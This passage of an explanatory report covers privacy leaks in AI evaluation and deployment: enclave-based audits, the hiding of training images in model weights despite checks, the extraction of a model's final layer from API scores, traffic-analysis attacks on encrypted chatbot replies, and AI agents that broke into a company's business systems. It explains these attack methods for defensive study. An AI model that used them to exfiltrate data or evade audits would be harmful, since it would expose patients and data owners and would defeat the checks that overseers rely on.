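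This compromise suits an auditor who knows in advance what to measure. But if a score is alarming, the auditor can't open the exchange to find out why. The parties could agree beforehand that the hospital will release flagged exchanges on request, which would be a further declassification. The compromise helps the engineer less, because debugging often requires looking at values that nobody expected to matter.

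South also studies zkSNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that don't need an enclave. A model owner can use one to show that a model achieved a claimed test result without revealing the model's weights. The auditor then doesn't have to trust a hardware maker, but whoever produces the proof must be able to read the weights.

### How much a score can reveal

A result of k bits has 2^k possible values. Over n runs, there are 2^(k·n) possible sequences of results, so the auditor can learn at most k · n bits. For 1,000 runs of an 8-bit score, the limit is

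1,000 · 8 = 8,000 bits

A check written to leak data could reach this limit by outputting one character of the patient's record per run. After 1,000 runs, the auditor would have enough text for a diagnosis and a list of drugs. A score that only measures safety reveals far less, and if *score* always gives the same number for the same exchange, running it again on that exchange reveals nothing new.

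The limit can also be stated as a chance of guessing:

P(correct guess after one result) ≤ 2^k · P(correct guess before)

If the auditor had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret, an 8-bit score could raise it to at most 256 in a million.

Neither formula accounts for how sensitive the information is. A single bit can reveal whether a patient is diabetic. Hur, Kim and colleagues point out in *DLBOX* that even a function that returns only whether a record equals a guessed value leaks something about the record.

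The parties can lower the limit by releasing less. If *score* returned only pass or fail, 1,000 runs could reveal at most 1,000 bits. If it returned one 8-bit average for 1,000 exchanges, the whole batch could reveal at most 8 bits. The parties must also count everything else the auditor can observe. If the running time depends on the record and the auditor can distinguish 16 different delays, each run can reveal up to 4 more bits. The enclave should therefore release every result after the same fixed time.

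### Two organisations and one enclave

OpenMined, which develops software for computing on private data, tested this kind of compromise with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, in which the institute played the owner of a secret test and Anthropic played the owner of a secret model. Such a test has to stay secret because a developer with the questions could train a model to pass it.

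Neither side used real secrets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential data. Each organisation also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. The evaluation then went as follows:

1. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions.
2. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, along with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it could run.
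3. They sent the model and the data over encrypted channels to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100.
4. The enclave ran the model on the data and gave the results only to the researcher who had started the evaluation.
5. The enclave shut down and erased what remained.

The institute didn't receive the weights, and Anthropic didn't receive the test data. But the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company might also want to hide. Trask and colleagues were working on a way to hide it.

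The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. At that rate, 100 separate evaluations would take almost 47 hours of joint meetings. Participants also found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

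The trial is good evidence that two organisations can agree on such a computation, but it provides little evidence about large models, which need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those GPUs could leak information. The trial also relied on AMD's SEV-SNP, which researchers have since broken in several ways.

### Private data hidden in a trained model

Limiting the number of bits released is of little use when the output is a whole model. Hur and colleagues consider a startup that rents medical images from a hospital to train a diagnostic model. The hospital could make the startup work in an isolated environment and release only the finished model. But ResNet18, one of the models they tested, takes up 42.6 megabytes, or about 340 million bits, and a dishonest developer can hide images in it.

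They tested several ways to do this on three sets of pictures, with increasingly strict checks on what the developer may take out. They counted a picture as leaked if the reconstruction was similar enough to the original and another model still classified it correctly. The table shows the largest number leaked by exporting one model:

| Check | Best remaining attack | Objects and animals (60,000) | Faces (20,000) | Chest X-rays (15,000) |
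|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copy the files | 60,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Output must be a model file | Write the pictures into the weights | 17,060 | 5,685 | 1,853 |
| Model must also be accurate | Train the model to memorise pictures | 2,470 | 113 | 53 |
| Training must not deliberately memorise | Reconstruct pictures from changes to the weights | About 3 | About 2 | 1 |
| DLBOX | Reconstruct pictures from the finished model | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

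The third row is the most worrying for a hospital because the model works well, so testing its accuracy doesn't reveal that it also contains 53 patients' X-rays.

DLBOX tries to ensure that the developer trains the model in the ordinary way, which means treating every picture alike. It enforces three rules:

- Every picture goes through the same alterations, such as random flips.
- The code calculates the model's error in the same way for every picture.
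- The updates to the weights use all the pictures.

DLBOX keeps the data in a protected virtual machine. The developer's code can call trusted software there to process the pictures, but gets back only references to the results. DLBOX records each operation and releases the model only if the training followed the rules. This added 4% to the training time on average.

Hur and colleagues consider it impossible to prevent all leaks, because a useful model has to retain some information about its training data. Their rules would also allow a developer who already knows part of a record to write an error formula that gives zero for every record without that part. The code would treat all the records alike, but only the targeted one would affect the model.

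DLBOX also makes debugging harder for an honest developer, who can't view the pictures or see error messages about them. The data owner can therefore allow a limited number of exceptions. Hur and colleagues think tens to a hundred exposed samples would be enough for typical development, and they count them all as leaked. The hospital would have to decide whether fixing the startup's code is worth letting the startup see up to a hundred patients' scans.

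### What correct answers reveal

Even if every function runs as agreed and only the hospital can read the reply, the reply can contain someone else's private information. South cites studies in which researchers reconstructed entire training examples from AI models. If the model owner had trained the model on other hospitals' records, a reply could repeat part of those records.

Replies can also reveal the weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted part of OpenAI's commercial models through the public interface, as they described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They used the token scores that the model's final matrix produces from a hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

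scores = (a, b, a + b)

The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can infer from this pattern that the hidden state has two numbers, and can also work out the matrix, except for the choice of coordinates. In a real model, the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so the scores follow many such patterns.

Carlini's team recovered the whole final matrix of two small models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the length of the hidden states in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack did not recover the other layers, and the models are long out of date. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still list model extraction among 44 ways to steal an AI company's know-how.

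Encrypting the weights wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the answers were correct and the customer was allowed to read them. The owner has to limit what the answers contain instead. The hospital needs only the text of a summary, so the owner can withhold the scores. A customer could still collect many answers and train another model to imitate them.

### Packet sizes and timing

The reply also has to travel from the cloud to the hospital. TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, hides the contents of a message but not its length:

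size of ciphertext = size of message + constant

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as it is ready. If each packet has a constant 20 bytes of overhead and the reply begins "The patient has", an eavesdropper might see packets of 23, 28 and 24 bytes. Subtracting 20 gives token lengths of 3, 8 and 4, counting the spaces before the second and third words.

In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from such lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

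In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions for comparison. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

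They measured success with a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker finds. A perfect attack scores 100%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and 71% on the most resistant one, Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

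McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper would find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. This projection is less certain than the scores, and they advise reading it conservatively. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get two or three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, and most flagged users would not have discussed money laundering.

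They tested three ways to disguise the traffic. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from batching than most of the models they tried:

| Fix | What the provider does | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Token batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

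Packet injection typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most other models tested.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. According to Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each message. Mistral does something similar.

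Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its service too small to matter in practice. That is plausible despite the score of 92.9%, because small drops in the score can make an attack much less useful when the topic is rare. But Microsoft is judging its own fix, and McDonald and Bar Or warn that better attacks could change the assessment.

Later research gives the hospital more reason to worry. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and batching have made the 2024 attack ineffective, but that a newer one, NetEcho, can still reconstruct text in specialised fields such as medicine and law by relying on their structured vocabulary.

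Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From encrypted traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7%. Random guessing would be right 10% and about 17% of the time. They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning, and identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran the models on their own server, so these figures don't measure how well commercial providers' fixes work. Their attacker also knew all the possible models, request types and tasks in advance, which a real eavesdropper might not.

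A service can also leak prompts to its other customers through timing. Some services save work by reusing the key-value cache when two prompts begin the same way, which makes the second reply start sooner. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which an attacker submits guesses and learns from a fast reply that another customer has used the same text. If the hospital's cache has a separate key for each request, the service can't reuse it for anyone else, which prevents this leak but also means the service must repeat the work.

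The hospital can avoid most of the traffic leak because it doesn't need to watch a summary appear word by word. The enclave could wait until the reply is complete, pad it to a fixed length and send it after a fixed delay. An eavesdropper would then learn only that the hospital had made a request. The hospital would have to wait longer, since every reply would take as long as the slowest one.

### Staff and office software

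People who are allowed to read a secret can pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how feasible each kind of theft would be for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. The experts rated leaks through staff as highly feasible for all five. An employee might describe a method in a conference talk or casual conversation. An attacker might also offer a bribe or get an accomplice hired.

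The ratings cover an AI company's know-how, not its users' data. But someone authorised to read a user's diagnosis can pass it on in conversation as easily as a training method, so an attacker can learn it without breaking the encryption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to much of a company's code could show staff information from compartments they aren't cleared for. The company could prevent this by giving each answer the labels of everything the assistant had read, as *AgentCrypt* does for database cells.

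An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 exposed data outside any model. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to find ways into the company's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party business software.

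AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages among the exposed data. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. It also said the agents didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

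Encrypting every function of Claude would not have protected the meeting notes or the messages. A hospital has similar systems for email, appointments and technical support. If a doctor pastes a patient's summary into a support request, anyone who breaks into the support software can read it without access to the model.
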